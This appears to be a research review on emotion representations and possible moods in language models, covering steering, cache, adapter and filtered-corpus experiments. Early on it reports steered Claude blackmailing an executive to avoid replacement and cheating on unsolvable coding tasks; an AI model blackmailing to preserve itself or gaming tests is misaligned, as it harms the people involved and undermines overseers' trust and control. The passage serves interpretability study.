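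Steering produced similar differences. The researchers added an emotion vector while Claude was reading the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, Claude would choose an activity over an equally rated one about 77% of the time after "blissful" steering and 15% after "hostile" steering, compared with 50% without steering. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed each emotion's original correlation with preference (*r* = 0.85).

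These preference results are about emotion towards the options themselves. Steering Claude while it reads about an activity may make that activity seem more blissful or more hostile, giving Claude a good reason to choose or avoid it. An incidental mood would come from something other than the activities and affect Claude's judgement of all of them.

Steering for longer also changed Claude's behaviour. In one test, an early version of Claude played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when steered towards desperation and none when steered towards calm. In programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly against desperation and about 70% when steered strongly towards it. Some of the steered programming transcripts showed no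 visible sign of desperation, so an internal emotion can affect what Claude does without first appearing in its words. This was hard to establish from Tak and colleagues' steering experiments because the steered reasoning was often openly emotional.

Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so valence does not explain the result. Because mood congruence is a claim about valence, the result supports the idea that specific emotions influence action more than it supports the idea of a general good or bad mood.

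### Whose emotion the vectors follow

The vectors change quickly with the text. At each token, they mostly represent the emotion relevant to what comes next, no matter whose emotion it is. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions for a time and may return to Claude's own when the story ends, according to Anthropic's summary of the study by Sofroniew and colleagues. This resembles the earlier example of a model that writes a widow's monologue and then checks code without gloom.

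One group of prompts separated the user's emotion from Claude's. For example, a user says that AI makes them nervous, and Claude would be expected to answer calmly. Activations at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those just before Claude's reply (*r* = 0.11). Activations just before the reply correlated more strongly with its emotional tone (*r* = 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59). So at the start of its turn, Claude already represents an emotion suited to its answer, which may be quite different from the user's.

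Emotions can still carry over within a passage. In one prompt, a user says their marriage has been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. In the later layers, the "happy" vector remained somewhat more active throughout the party description in the "good" version, and the difference grew just before Claude's reply. In other prompts, where two people had different emotions, mentioning one of them again reactivated the vector for that person's emotion, while the vector for the other's stayed low. Both results fit a system that looks up a character's emotion when needed.

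The researchers also looked for a mood that was active all the time. They generated dialogues whose characters had an assigned emotion but did not always express it, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activations. The classifier was right 76% of the time when the character was hiding the emotion and 39% when the conversation was about a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for guessing among the 15 emotions.

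The neutral-topic result comes closest to showing persistence, because the emotion had nothing to do with the conversation. But when the researchers applied the classifier to ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. They suspect the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They conclude that if Claude represents a character's lasting mood, it probably either uses a more complicated form than a single direction or stores the mood in the keys and values of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it.

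Claude represents different speakers' emotions separately, but it has no set of vectors reserved for its own. In dialogues where the human and the assistant had different emotions, the researchers found one set of vectors for whoever was speaking and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker. The vectors for the current speaker were nearly the same whether that speaker was the human or the assistant, and much the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". In people, by contrast, a mood belongs to one person and affects how that person sees everybody else.

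### A representation learned from text, with real effects

The study rules out the strongest sceptical view, that no internal variable lies behind a model's emotional behaviour. Among the text-based mechanisms, it counts against simple word association and fits narrator inference well. Vectors derived from stories about fictional people also work for the assistant.

Evidence from other models also suggests that the vectors come from learning to predict text. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the first part of the method on the base model Gemma 2 27B. As in Claude, the emotion vectors differed mainly in how positive or negative the emotion was. Positions on this axis correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The correlation was already 0.48 in the model's token embeddings,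 the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the network processes any context. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two other open models.

Hollowell used stories that Claude had written, so these results describe how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it. Similar axes also don't show that the two models use emotions in the same way, and Hollowell did not test steering. But the similarity makes it unlikely that assistant training created Claude's emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found that this training mainly changed when the vectors become active, making Claude more "gloomy" and "reflective" and less "enthusiastic".

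They describe Claude as having functional emotions, meaning human-like emotional behaviour that comes from internal representations of emotions. They take no position on whether Claude feels anything, but they warn against dismissing the vectors as mere character simulation. The blackmail and programming results support this warning, because the character whose emotion changed was also the one acting.

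Whether Claude has functional *moods* is less clear. The activity of its emotion vectors resembles emotions in Faul and LaBar's sense, since it is a short-lived reaction to something in particular. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that it may be wrong to expect lasting activity from a transformer. A brain has to keep a mood going, whereas a transformer can reconstruct an emotion at each token by attending to earlier text. A state reconstructed thousands of times could affect behaviour just as a continuous one would.

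That reply is convincing about behaviour, so the lack of a persistent signal is only modest evidence against a functional mood. But on that account, the continuity may lie in the text and the activations stored for it. The main experiments did not test whether an emotion from one topic changed Claude's interpretation of another, which is what mood congruence requires. A direct test would be to give Claude a sad passage and then an ambiguous email, and check whether suppressing the "sad" vector removed any extra gloom from its interpretation of the email.

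### Traces that remain when the text is the same

A transformer usually stores the keys and values it has computed in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Because the cached keys and values for a token depend on everything before it, two copies of a model can have identical text in front of them but different caches.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used this fact to separate the effects of words from those of hidden activations. Their models first wrote about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, with no steering. The researchers then had each model process the same text again while steering it towards positive or negative emotion, but only during the parts about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue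 in. If *p*_S and *p*_U are the probabilities of choosing the steered and unsteered zones, the preference for the steered zone is

*m* = log *p*_S − log *p*_U,

and the hidden effect is the value of *m* with the steered cache minus its value with an ordinary one.

Models were more likely to choose the zone under positive steering and less likely to under negative steering, in proportion to the steering's strength. The effect was robust in five of seven open models, while random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Since the text was identical in every condition, a model's own gloomy or cheerful words cannot explain the result. Berg and Kaiser also cite Sauers and colleagues, who found emotion-related traces in activations hundreds of tokens after brief steering.

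But the model seems to have stored "this zone is pleasant" instead of "I felt good there". The effect was about as large when the text described another person's visit, and it also changed the model's predictions about what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. The measure would also miss most of the effect of a general mood, because a mood that made both zones equally less attractive would leave *m* unchanged. To detect a general mood, the researchers could add a third place that the model had never written about and ask the model to rate all three.

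The result also complicates the corpus explanation. In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and still small after fine-tuning on example conversations. It appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Pretraining on human writing may have produced the representation of valence, but later training seems to have made it influence this kind of choice.

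In another experiment, the same model could choose to remove an "adjustment" to its internal activations but was not told what the adjustment did. It removed negative steering more often when the steering was stronger, and significantly more often than it removed random steering. This is closer to regulation than the relaxation exercises were, because the model itself chose to remove the steering. However, it had already written some text under the steering when it decided, so it may have been reacting to how that text read.

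### Storing an emotion and putting it back

Activations do not carry over from one conversation to the next unless someone stores them. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) stored the emotional part of a small model's activations as a vector while the model, Gemma 3 1B, read about an experience. When a later scene resembled that experience, a program added the vector back while the model was writing.

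In one experiment, the stored experiences included a robbery and a dog bite in an abandoned warehouse district, and pleasant visits to a market. The model then continued new scenes that resembled the warehouse district to different degrees. Another model rated the threat in each continuation from 1 to 10, without knowing which method had produced it. With no memory, the rating rose by 0.56 points for each step up in similarity. It rose by 0.80 with the stored vector and by 1.20 with a written reminder of the experiences.

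In another experiment, the model chose between a blue path that had gone badly for earlier travellers and a red one that had gone well. It strongly preferred blue to begin with.

| What the model received | Chose the better path |
|---|---|
| No memory | 20% |
| Stored emotion vector only | 22% |
| Written reminder only | 52% |
| Written reminder and stored vector | 80% |

Glover compares this with patients whose brain damage leaves their knowledge intact but weakens the emotional signals that usually guide decisions. On this interpretation, the vector made the model more likely to act on its knowledge, but had no effect alone because the model had nothing to connect it to.

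The result is interesting but weakly supported. Glover chose the steering strength after weaker settings had failed to change the decisions, and at that strength about half of the responses were off topic. Each percentage comes from only 40 valid responses. None of the four conditions used a random vector, although random disturbance should push choices towards 50%, not 80%. A fear vector might also work by making the model give more weight to the reminder's words about injuries, which wouldn't require anything like a remembered feeling.

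The study has a more basic limitation as evidence of persistence. Glover's program, rather than the model, stored the emotion, determined when it was relevant and put it back. Similarly, in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, the designers added a valence variable to the agents and wrote the rule that carried it from one turn to the next. Both studies show what a lasting emotional state could do if a model had one. Glover's stored emotions also returned only in similar situations, so they resemble emotional memories more than an incidental mood.

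### Tests that could separate the explanations

Deleting the sad passage before the second task cannot show whether a mood persists if the experimenter also deletes everything the passage influenced and processes the remaining text again. The model's weights are fixed, so the same input gives the same probabilities whatever the model read earlier, and the effect would disappear even if the model had been in a functional mood a moment before. Present models therefore cannot carry a mood from one conversation to another without stored notes, stored activations or further training, which can leave lasting beliefs.

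In a more informative version, the model would read a sad or neutral passage and then a page of neutral text, such as a recipe. The experimenter would remove the passage and its keys and values from the cache but keep the recipe's, which were computed while the passage was still visible. A new speaker would then ask the assistant to interpret an ambiguous email. Any remaining difference between the sad and neutral conditions would have to come from traces of the passage in the recipe's keys and values. Removing part of a cache may disturb a model in other ways, so the neutral passage should be removed in the same way. Ho and colleagues suggest a simpler variation for their gambling task, in which researchers would remove or weaken emotional memories after particular wins or losses.

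Another test would make the user sad but keep the assistant calm. The user describes a bereavement, and the experimenter writes even-tempered replies for the assistant. The assistant then gives its own interpretation of the email and predicts the user's. Word association predicts gloom in both answers, whereas narrator inference predicts it only in the prediction about the user. If the assistant's own interpretation became gloomier, researchers could check whether activity on the vectors for the current speaker had shifted toward sadness at the start of the assistant's turn.

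Reversing the roles, with a sad assistant and a cheerful user, would not separate narrator inference from a functional mood, because the assistant narrates its own replies, so both accounts predict gloomier ones. Having the sad assistant write a story about a cheerful character who receives the ambiguous email would help. If the model is only tracking whoever is speaking, the character should take the email well. If the assistant has a mood that works like a person's, some of it might affect how the character takes the email.

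| Test | Word association | Narrator inference | Functional mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sad passage, keep the later cache and change the speaker | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Gloomier interpretation |
| Sad user, calm assistant | Gloom in both answers | Gloom only when predicting the user | Assistant gloomier only if its own state has changed |
| Sad assistant writes a cheerful character | Character slightly gloomier | Character unaffected | Character gloomier |
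| Sad assistant does arithmetic | No effect | No effect on accuracy | Possible change in effort |

The predictions for a functional mood are the least certain, because such a mood could be weak or affect only some kinds of judgement. Narrator inference could also predict a small effect in the story test if sad authors in the training text write gloomier characters.

Arithmetic is a useful test because the answer hardly depends on the narrator. A sad narrator and a happy one should both write that 17 × 24 is 408, so a text predictor has little reason to change its answer when the narrator is sad. Existing results fit this. Xu and colleagues found small changes, and *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* reports that emotional prefixes had small average effects, which varied between tasks, models and emotions without a uniform pattern. But the absence of an effect on accuracy is also only weak evidence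 against a functional mood, since people in low moods can usually still multiply.

Effort may be a better measure than accuracy. An experimenter could give the model long calculations, let it decide how often to check its work or when to stop, and steer it towards sadness with no emotional words in the prompt. Sad characters in fiction give up easily, so a model that stopped early might be following the folk theory. If the model changed how often it checked its work in a way people had not predicted, and sad people doing the same calculations showed the same change, the result would be harder to trace to that theory.

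## Changing the training text to test the explanation

Most of the experiments so far used finished models whose training text nobody had checked for passages that might explain their behaviour. Researchers who control the training text can test the corpus explanation more directly. They can add text of a known kind and see how far its effects spread, or remove the suspected pairings and see whether mood congruence still develops. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using beliefs about the self instead of moods. Linguists have taken the second approach to study points of grammar, and researchers could adapt their methods to mood.

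### Training a model on one belief

Wu and colleagues started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a person's core beliefs about themselves shape their immediate reactions, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and whether they try. For example, someone who believes they are incapable may react to a new task by thinking "I'll get this wrong", remember past failures and put any success down to luck.

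The researchers used ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, as a speaker who held one of six beliefs. Three beliefs were negative (that the speaker is worthless, unlovable or incapable) and three were their opposites (worthy, lovable or capable). Each belief had about 343 reactions, all answering questions such as "What went through your mind?" At most 1.2% of them contained words naming the belief. For each belief, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed.

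The experiment compared three accounts of what a model might learn from this training. If it learns only an association between the wording of the reactions and the questions that prompted them, its answers to other kinds of question should not change in any consistent direction. If it learns a register, meaning a generally negative or positive way of talking, training on "incapable" should increase "worthless" and "unlovable" answers as much as "incapable" ones. If it learns a construct, meaning the belief itself, "incapable" answers should increase the most, even for kinds of question that the training never included.

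To test these predictions, clinicians wrote an inventory of 96 situations, with 12 at each of eight levels of Beck's theory. One level covers immediate thoughts, the kind of reaction in the training text. Others cover coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. Each situation comes with six first-person replies, one for each belief. The model writes nothing, and its choice is the reply *r* with the highest average log-probability per token,

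score(*r* | *c*) = (1/|*r*|) Σₜ log *p*(*r*ₜ | *c*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁),

where *c* contains the situation and the question, and |*r*| is the number of tokens in the reply. Nine clinically trained raters, who did not know which belief each reply was meant to express, identified it 79.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

### How far the belief spread

The main results come from five levels that the training questions did not cover. Averaged over the six beliefs, the trained belief's share of choices rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41% across models, an increase of 14 to 24 percentage points. For attention and memory, the level closest to mood-congruent recall, the increase was 8 to 21 points. Items at that level concern what a person notices or remembers, but the models only chose between written answers.

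A general change in tone explains only part of this. After training, about 77% of Llama-3.1-8B's choices had the same valence as the trained belief. If the model had learned only a tone, it would have divided these choices equally among the three beliefs of that valence, about 26% each. The trained belief would then have gained 9 percentage points, but it gained about 23. The exception was "unlovable". Training on it increased "worthless" answers more than "unlovable" ones. The clinicians also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

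Wu and colleagues tested several other explanations. Adapters trained on neutral replies to the same situations did not reproduce the shift. None of the inventory's replies appeared word for word in the training text, but the shift was larger for items whose intended replies had a greater advantage in resembling that text. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 39 points for the third of items with the greatest advantage and 15 points for the third with the smallest.

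They also fitted a statistical model of how much more or less likely each reply became. The coefficient for the trained belief was 0.36, twice the coefficient for valence. When they controlled for how similar the replies were in meaning to the training text, it was 0.51, with a wide 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.78. This supports the construct account over the other two but does not show that the construct resembles anything in people.

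The spread may follow the clinical theory of how beliefs work more closely than it follows how people think. In a sample of 515 adults, people who chose one negative belief at one level were hardly more likely to choose the same belief at another level than to choose a different negative belief (the correlations differed by only 0.01). The models separated the negative beliefs more sharply, partly because each adapter was trained on just one. But GPT-4o and the tested models were probably also trained on a lot of writing about cognitive behavioural therapy, and the training text and the inventory use the same definitions of the six beliefs.

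### Knowing the answer and saying "I don't know"

The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. They compared models trained on "incapable" with models trained on "capable", using only questions that both had answered correctly without the extra option. In one set of Llama-3.1-8B adapters, the average probability of "I don't know" was 9.8% for the incapable version and 3.1% for the capable one. In Qwen3-8B, the probabilities were 20.3% and 3.6%. Across five sets of adapters, the incapable versions were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know".

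Without the extra option, the two versions got about the same number of questions right, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference. Copying a phrase from the training text does not explain it either, because "I don't know" appeared in four of the "incapable" reactions and five of the "worthless" ones, yet training on "worthless" had a smaller effect.

The corpus explanation can account for this result. People who think they are incapable probably write "I don't know" more often, so a model that has learned to predict such a narrator should do the same. But what the model had learned about a narrator changed whether it answered factual questions it could otherwise answer. This makes the result more relevant to functional moods than a change in questionnaire scores would be.

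Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses that behaves as the theory predicts, and they make no claim about experience. Their adapters differ from moods because an adapter favours a particular claim about the speaker and stays active until someone removes it. The study did not test long conversations or the models' responses to contrary evidence, so it provides little information about discounting or regulation.

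### Two warnings for studies of mood

Wu and colleagues also described the belief in the prompt instead of training the model on it, and this too shifted choices at the untrained levels. But when they controlled for similarity in meaning, the coefficient for the described belief fell from 0.28 to 0.02, with an interval of −0.11 to 0.15. The descriptions had made a reply more likely the more it resembled replies expressing the belief, with no clear additional effect of the belief itself.

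Most studies of mood in language models use prompts. A sad passage in a prompt might make any text with a similar meaning more likely. That would be a broader version of word association, based on the meaning of whole sentences instead of single words.

The similarity result has limits, however. The descriptions named some of the patterns that the inventory measures, which makes similarity unusually likely to explain the choices. One of the two similarity measures also compares each reply with the reply for the described belief in the same item, so it overlaps with the effect the researchers were trying to isolate. Beyond changing questionnaire answers, the prompts reproduced the behavioural effects of training in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, including a greater tendency to say "I don't know" in three of the four models tested.

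The other warning concerns the trained models. Suppose training makes "I always get things wrong" more likely after a question about a late bus, but makes it almost as much more likely after the instruction "Say something." The change then has little to do with the bus. To check for this, Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's score after that neutral stem from its score after the situation:

adjusted score = score(*r* | situation and question) − score(*r* | "Say something.").

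Adjusting the scores reduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B from more than 20 points to 6.1. Among choices with the same valence as the trained belief, the share matching that belief fell to 35.9%, close to the 33.3% expected if the model had learned only a register. So this model had mostly become more likely to talk like someone with the belief, whatever the topic, and showed little sign of interpreting each situation through that belief.

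The subtraction may remove too much, because a person with a low opinion of themselves might say something gloomy even with nothing to interpret. But a model that only produces more gloomy sentences in general isn't interpreting anything. If a sad passage makes a model more likely to interpret an email as "she is angry with me", researchers should therefore check how much more likely the passage makes that sentence when there is no email. The studies of ambiguous scenes and sentence completion would be good places to start.

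Wu and colleagues also trained other adapters on the same sentences presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam, or as examples on a therapy worksheet. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift at untrained levels was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were Sam's thoughts and 11.2 when they came from the worksheet. With each presentation, the models' judgements about themselves, Sam and a stranger called Jordan changed by similar amounts. The training therefore seems to have changed the models' expectations about how people think, more than their beliefs about one particular self.

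The 343 brief reactions contain very little about what incapable people remember or how they explain success, so the models must already have learned most of those connections, most likely from pretraining on human writing. Adding training text can show which patterns a model activates together, but to find out where the model learned to group them, researchers would have to remove text before pretraining.

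### What happens when linguists remove the evidence

Linguists have developed a method for this, called filtered-corpus training. They remove every example of a grammatical pattern from a corpus, train a new model on the rest and test whether it has learned the pattern anyway. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains the distinction between direct evidence, which is the pattern itself, and indirect evidence, which is other text from which a learner could infer the pattern.

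Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" comes before a plural noun. They removed all 2,448 examples they could find from a corpus of 11.5 million utterances. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than each of four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the items, and models trained on the reduced corpus still passed 47%.

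They traced some of this success to more common phrases that also treat a plural quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "6 months is a long time". When they also removed these phrases, the models gave the target phrases much lower probabilities. Removing a larger amount of random text had less effect.

Mood congruence is a tendency rather than a rule, so *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison. English speakers can say "I gave the dog a bone" or "I gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Yao and colleagues trained small models on several versions of an 88-million-word corpus and measured how strongly each model's preference between the two orders correlated with phrase length.

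| Sentences of this type in the training text | Correlation in the short-first direction |
|---|---|
| Left as people wrote them | 0.43 |
| Included equally in both orders | 0.33 |
| Removed | 0.24 |
| All switched to the other order | About zero |

A weaker preference therefore remained when the direct evidence was balanced or removed, and reversing all of that evidence only neutralised the preference. To find its source, Yao and colleagues reordered the phrases in the remaining sentences. When short phrases generally came first, the models preferred short-first order in the test sentences, and this preference disappeared as more long phrases came first in the corpus. The models had applied the general English tendency to put short phrases first to a sentence type that almost never appeared in their training text.

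In both studies, the researchers had to guess which related text might matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for it using influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributes to a particular behaviour. If *L* measures how badly a model does on a grammatical test, the estimated change in *L* from leaving out sentence *i* is

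Δ*L* ≈ (1/*N*) *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ.

*N* is the number of training sentences, *q* is the direction of weight change that raises *L* fastest, and *g*ᵢ is the direction that most quickly raises the model's prediction penalty on sentence *i*. *H* describes how the average penalty curves as the weights change. Roughly, a sentence scores highly if learning to predict it also makes the model better at the test. Dai and colleagues used an approximation that also keeps a few sentences with very large effects from dominating.

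The study examined 15 grammatical patterns. Among the 60,000 most influential sentences for each pattern, the median share of direct evidence was only 5.7%. Removing 60,000 influential sentences that were not direct evidence and retraining the model lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. A filter that removes direct evidence for a pattern can therefore miss most of the text that supports it.

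These results concern grammar, and interpretation may be harder to learn indirectly. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues found that models trained on about as much text as a person encounters could generalise to the form of the rare expression "let alone", but not to its meaning. A model trained on that much text might not be able to interpret an ambiguous email at all, whether or not the text included the sad narrators.

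### An AI that has never read about consciousness

Philosophers have proposed a similar restriction on training text to deal with the gaming problem. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes and criticises Schneider and Edwin Turner's AI Consciousness Test, which uses questions such as "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" The developers must keep the AI off the internet and prevent it from learning much about consciousness. Schneider argues that if the AI can still talk fluently about ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies, the best explanation is that it knows consciousness from its own experience. Passing is meant to be good evidence of consciousness, but failing doesn't show that the AI lacks it, since an infant would fail too.

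*Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness* describes the OpenAI co-founder's similar suggestion to train an AI on mundane text about objects and places. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) raises the question of whether anyone can build a language model that describes consciousness without having been trained on anything close to it.

Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that the AI has to know enough to understand the questions without knowing enough to fake the answers. To answer the question about deletion, it needs the concept of survival and words for its reaction. But if it can link deletion to death and death to sadness, it can give a suitable answer by association. They call the right amount of knowledge an "epistemic sweet spot" and assume for the sake of argument that developers can find it.

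For mood, the range of suitable training text is even smaller. A model must understand sadness for a sad passage to affect it as a sad passage, and anything that teaches it what sadness is will also teach it that sadness goes with bad things. If developers removed all writing about feelings, they would need to induce the mood another way, such as through a long run of failed tasks. Even then, a model that became pessimistic might only have learned that things tend to go wrong. A filtering experiment for mood therefore needs a narrower target than Schneider's test, and should remove the suspected pairing but keep the rest of the writing about sadness.

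### A filtering experiment for mood

The researchers would first define the pairing, such as a narrator who is in a low mood for an unrelated reason and interprets an ambiguous event. They would find candidate passages with corpus search tools, have people label a sample and train a classifier to find the rest. They should remove doubtful cases as well as clear ones. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes this approach for grammar, where the researchers accepted some wrong removals and then read a random sample of the remaining text.

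Deleting only the sad narrators' negative interpretations would reverse the pairing between sadness and negative interpretation instead of removing it. In the toy corpus, this would remove the 1,400 sad narrators who saw a snub and leave the 600 who did not. A model trained on the remaining text would learn that sad narrators never see snubs, while 30% of other narrators do.

Following Yao and colleagues, the experiment should compare several altered versions of the corpus:

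- **Balanced:** Removing 1,143 of the sad narrators who saw a snub leaves 257 who saw one and 600 who did not. Their rate is then 30%, the same as for everyone else.
- **Matched control:** Removing 800 sad narrators who saw a snub and 343 who did not leaves 600 and 257. This corpus has as many sad narrators as the balanced one, but keeps their original rate of 70%.
- **Pairing absent:** Removing all 2,000 sad narrators who face the ambiguous event leaves no direct evidence either way. Other writing by and about sad people stays in. A separate control would remove the same amount of random text.
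- **Reversed:** Rewriting the endings makes sad narrators see a snub 30% of the time and other narrators 70% of the time. People should check the rewriting, because a language model might add its own associations.

The balanced corpus and its matched control are the most useful pair because they are the same size and differ only in how 857 sad narrators interpret the event. In a real corpus, the researchers should also match the removed passages for length and word frequency, as Dai and colleagues did. They could then repeat some of the remaining text so that every model trains on the same number of tokens, as Misra and Mahowald did.

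The filter will miss some passages. Yao and colleagues read 4,000 sentences that their filter had passed and found one it should have caught, which suggests that it missed about 2,250 in the corpus. To offset them, they added 2,250 sentences with the opposite word order. But one miss in 4,000 is compatible with more than 10,000 missed sentences in the corpus, although they call their estimate a conservative upper limit. Sad narrators' interpretations are harder to recognise than a grammatical pattern, so a filter for them would probably miss more and need checking on a larger sample.

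The researchers would then train a new model from scratch on each corpus, with the same starting weights and the same order of text, and repeat this with several sets of starting weights. Each model would read a sad or neutral passage followed by a new ambiguous event. For each passage, the researchers would compare the probabilities of a negative and a charitable interpretation. Mood congruence is then

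*C* = log[*p*(negative | sad) / *p*(charitable | sad)] − log[*p*(negative | neutral) / *p*(charitable | neutral)].

A model that learned the toy corpus's rates exactly, and could tell each narrator's mood, would have a *C* of 1.69 on the original corpus, 0 on the balanced one and −1.69 on the reversed one. The researchers should report *C* with and without subtracting the scores after a neutral stem. They should also check that each model can still recognise a sad narrator, because losing that ability would also remove mood congruence.

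| Training corpus | If only direct evidence matters | If indirect evidence also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Original, or with matched or random removal | Full effect | Full effect |
| Balanced | No effect | Weaker effect |
| Pairing absent | No effect | Weaker effect |
| Reversed | Reversed effect | Near zero, or weakly reversed |

The grammar studies make the right-hand column more likely to be correct. The table has no separate column for a functional mood because a model could acquire such a mood from either kind of evidence, and nobody knows which passages it would need.

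The main obstacle is the amount of computing needed. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with different text removed, which took most of the study's 5,700 GPU-hours, although each model had only 67 million parameters. A model that can interpret a colleague's email would have to be much larger. Continuing to train an existing model on reversed passages would take less computing, but it would only show whether new text can override the effect, not whether the effect develops without the pairing.

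### Why the effect might survive

A filter that removed every passage in which a sad narrator interprets an ambiguous event negatively would still leave plenty of indirect evidence. The remaining text could include a widow who remembers only the bad years of her marriage, a frightened child who mistakes a coat for an intruder, and a cheerful narrator who assumes that a silent friend was busy. Together, such passages could teach a model that feelings and interpretations tend to match. Psychology textbooks describe the pattern explicitly. Such explanatory text could have a substantial effect, since the therapy worksheets in the study by Wu and colleagues produced about half as much spread as first-person replies.

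The researchers could use influence functions to find this text and remove it too. But each round would remove more of what people have written about sadness, and some indirect evidence would always be left. The researchers should therefore agree in advance on how much of the effect should remain after removing, for example, the most influential 2% of passages.

If the effect survived, that would therefore be weak evidence of a functional mood. Suppose the effect had a 70% chance of surviving because of indirect evidence alone, and an 85% chance if the model also had a functional mood. Someone who was 5% confident that the model had a functional mood would become about 6% confident after seeing the effect survive.

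Udell and Schwitzgebel's "audience problem" is a related objection to Schneider's test. People who want the test usually worry that an AI could appear conscious through a mechanism that involves no consciousness. Restricting the AI's training text does not change its mechanism, so they should still have that worry after the AI passes. Similarly, someone who thinks a text predictor can show mood congruence without a mood has little reason to change their mind when one trained on less text shows it too. Researchers would have to look inside the filtered model to check for a functional mood. An internal state that carried a sad passage's effects into the model's own unrelated decisions would be evidence of a functional mood, whatever text the model had learned from.

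### Why the effect might disappear

If mood congruence disappeared from the balanced model but not from its matched control, the pairing of mood and interpretation in the training text would have been necessary for the effect in models of that kind. This result would confirm the corpus explanation that the models learned the tendency from how sad narrators interpret events. It would be hard to explain if the effect came only from following instructions or from gloomy words.

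If filtering out text that pairs moods with matching judgements removed the effect, that would not show that the original model lacked a functional mood. Someone who had never learned to read would not be saddened by a letter about a death, but that does not mean that people who can read only imitate sadness. Similarly, training on the pairing might be how a represented mood comes to affect a model's interpretations. Removing the pairing would then remove the functional mood too, and the filtered model would behave the same whether or not the original had one.

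Removing the pairings can show whether they are needed, but the corpus explanation is that they are enough. To test this, researchers could add an invented pairing to the corpus, in which narrators who have just eaten toast interpret a friend's silence as a snub 70% of the time and other narrators do so 30% of the time. If the trained model then made this interpretation more often when a new narrator mentioned toast, text alone would have produced the pattern, because eating toast is not thought to cause a mood of its own.

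The researchers could then compare toast with sadness. If both changed the model's interpretations by the same amount, and their effects spread equally far to other kinds of judgement, sadness would need no special explanation. If sadness had a larger or broader effect even though its direct pairings were no more common, the difference would have to come from indirect evidence or from something else about how the model represents sadness. Influence functions could help separate these two explanations by showing how much of the difference depends on related text.
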